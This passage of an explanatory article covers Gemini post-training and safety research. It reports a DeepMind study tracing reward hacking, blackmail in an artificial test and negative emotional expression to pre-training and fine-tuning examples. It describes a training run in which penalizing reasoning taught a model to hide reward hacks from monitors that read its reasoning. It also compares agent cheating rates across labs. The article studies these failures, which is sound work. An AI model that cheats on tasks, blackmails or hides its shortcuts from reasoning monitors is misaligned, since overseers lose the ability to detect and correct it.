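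The results also point to the earlier work. The largest jump was from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to Argon, which raised the Terminal-Bench score from about 4% to 57%, and Argon is the model Zoph could have influenced least. If he has affected Gemini at all so far, the effect is probably in the smaller gains of Carbon and Neon, mixed in with the effects of everything else Google was doing. A clearer sign would be a later model whose post-training Google publicly credits to his team.

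### Behaviour learned from examples

Google wanted more than better scores from post-training, which also shapes whether a model refuses dangerous requests, cheats on tasks or hides what it is doing. In June 2026, two months before Zoph's announcement, researchers at Google DeepMind investigated which stage of training produces such behaviour in Gemini.

The team started with versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pre-trained, and gave them only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on Google's normal collection of example answers. They compared these SFT-only models with the finished ones, which had also been through reinforcement learning and the other later stages. If those later stages caused a behaviour, the SFT-only models should show it much less or not at all.

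They compared the models in four ways:

- **Moral dilemmas.** A second AI model judged how often the model made the wrong choice, and how often it seemed to realise that it was being tested.
- **Harmful requests.** The team counted unsafe answers, as well as needless refusals of harmless requests that only looked dangerous.
- **A chance to cheat.** The model had to make a program run faster, as measured by a timing script that it could not edit. An AI judge counted the attempts in which it cheated.
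- **Ordinary use.** The team ran both versions on 50,000 anonymised prompts from users of a free Google service and had AI judges look for various kinds of bad behaviour.

The SFT-only and finished models behaved very similarly throughout, which the researchers had not expected. They concluded that most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour comes from pre-training and SFT combined. The cheating result is the most surprising, because people usually blame reward hacking on reinforcement learning.

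The team warned that the result might not apply to other companies' models or to later versions of Gemini. They also thought many of the problems the judges flagged in ordinary use were false alarms. The comparison shows that Google's reinforcement learning had not changed these behaviours much in two models, not that reinforcement learning is unable to change them.

Reinforcement learning may also have had an indirect effect. In a follow-up post, the same Google DeepMind team described the SFT examples as rollouts, which are records of a model's attempts at a task. If an earlier Gemini model produced them after its own reinforcement learning, the new model could acquire behaviours from that training by imitating the examples. This is an inference from the team's wording, though the team calls some of the behaviours hereditary.

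The follow-up reported that removing the bad examples before training often works surprisingly poorly. The team examined seven possible reasons. They concentrated on three traits that SFT-only Gemini had and other models did not: expressing negative emotions, being confused about the date, and committing blackmail in a highly artificial test in which a model acts as a company's agent.

For someone in charge of post-training, the example answers therefore deserve as much attention as the rewards. The finding falls within Zoph's field, but nobody has reported that he is working on it.

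### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

Google disclosed a different problem in its October safety report. Developers can read a reasoning model's written thinking for signs of cheating. In one training run, Google accidentally penalized shortcuts in this written reasoning as well as in the result. The run was small and was not part of any model that Google released. Cheng (2026) quoted the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

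Such a penalty can backfire. Suppose a model gets 1 point for passing a test and loses 0.5 if its reasoning mentions a shortcut. An honest attempt passes 40% of the time, so it earns 0.4 points on average. A shortcut that always passes earns 0.5 if the model mentions it and 1 if it doesn't. Reinforcement learning therefore favours taking the shortcut without mentioning it, even though the penalty was meant to discourage cheating.

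Google's figures fit this explanation:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Hacking-related words in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

By the end of the run, a monitor that reads the reasoning would miss roughly four times as many reward hacks as at the start, assuming that the 26% rise applies to the number of hacks. For every 100 hacks at the start, 89 are visible in the reasoning and 11 are not. By the end there are 126, of which 80 are visible and 46 are not. The drop in hacking-related words would have made the training seem to work to anyone who tracked only the wording. That drop is much larger than the drop in visible hacks, probably because the model also used fewer such words when it did mention a hack.

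Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, and the model went on mentioning hacks about as often as before. The penalty, and not just the longer training, therefore probably caused the change. These results come from one small run and one comparison, so the exact percentages may not hold for larger models.

Cheng added that Gemini was a particular concern because Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than all current models on a test of how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning when asked to. A model with that skill could more easily leave out something a monitor is looking for. Nobody had measured this skill when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the test didn't exist yet.

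A head of post-training has to prevent mistakes like this one, because they come from the details of how a team connects a reward to a model's output. Nothing public links Zoph to the run or to Google's decision to disclose it.

### How often Gemini models cheat

In early December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which can be used to compare laboratories. It covers 25 scenarios in which an AI agent must complete a task, and records the share of runs in which the agent cheats.

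| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Neon cheated about twice as often as Anthropic's model and ten times as often as OpenAI's. The gap between Google's own two models is far larger, with the rate falling from 62.8% to 8.0%. Better post-training may explain part of that fall, but the two models also differ in size, generation and pre-training. The June experiments also suggest that the choice of SFT examples could matter as much as any change to the rewards. Without intermediate versions of the models to test, the figures aren't enough to separate these causes, let alone identify the people responsible.

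Google's own numbers for Carbon are much lower. Google reported that Carbon tried to cheat in 0.4% of its attempts at Terminal-Bench 4.0 and never succeeded, and that serious warnings of misaligned behaviour in its internal coding environment had fallen by nearly 80% (杨, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon 登顶全球智能指数榜首*).

Neon's 8.0% doesn't necessarily mean it is less honest than Carbon. Terminal-Bench measures whether an agent can do a job, while Gray Swan's scenarios come from a set of safety tests and presumably give the agent more chances to cheat. METR found a similar gap with OpenAI's o3 between two sets of tasks. A fair comparison would need Carbon's result on Gray Swan's scenarios or Neon's on Google's test.
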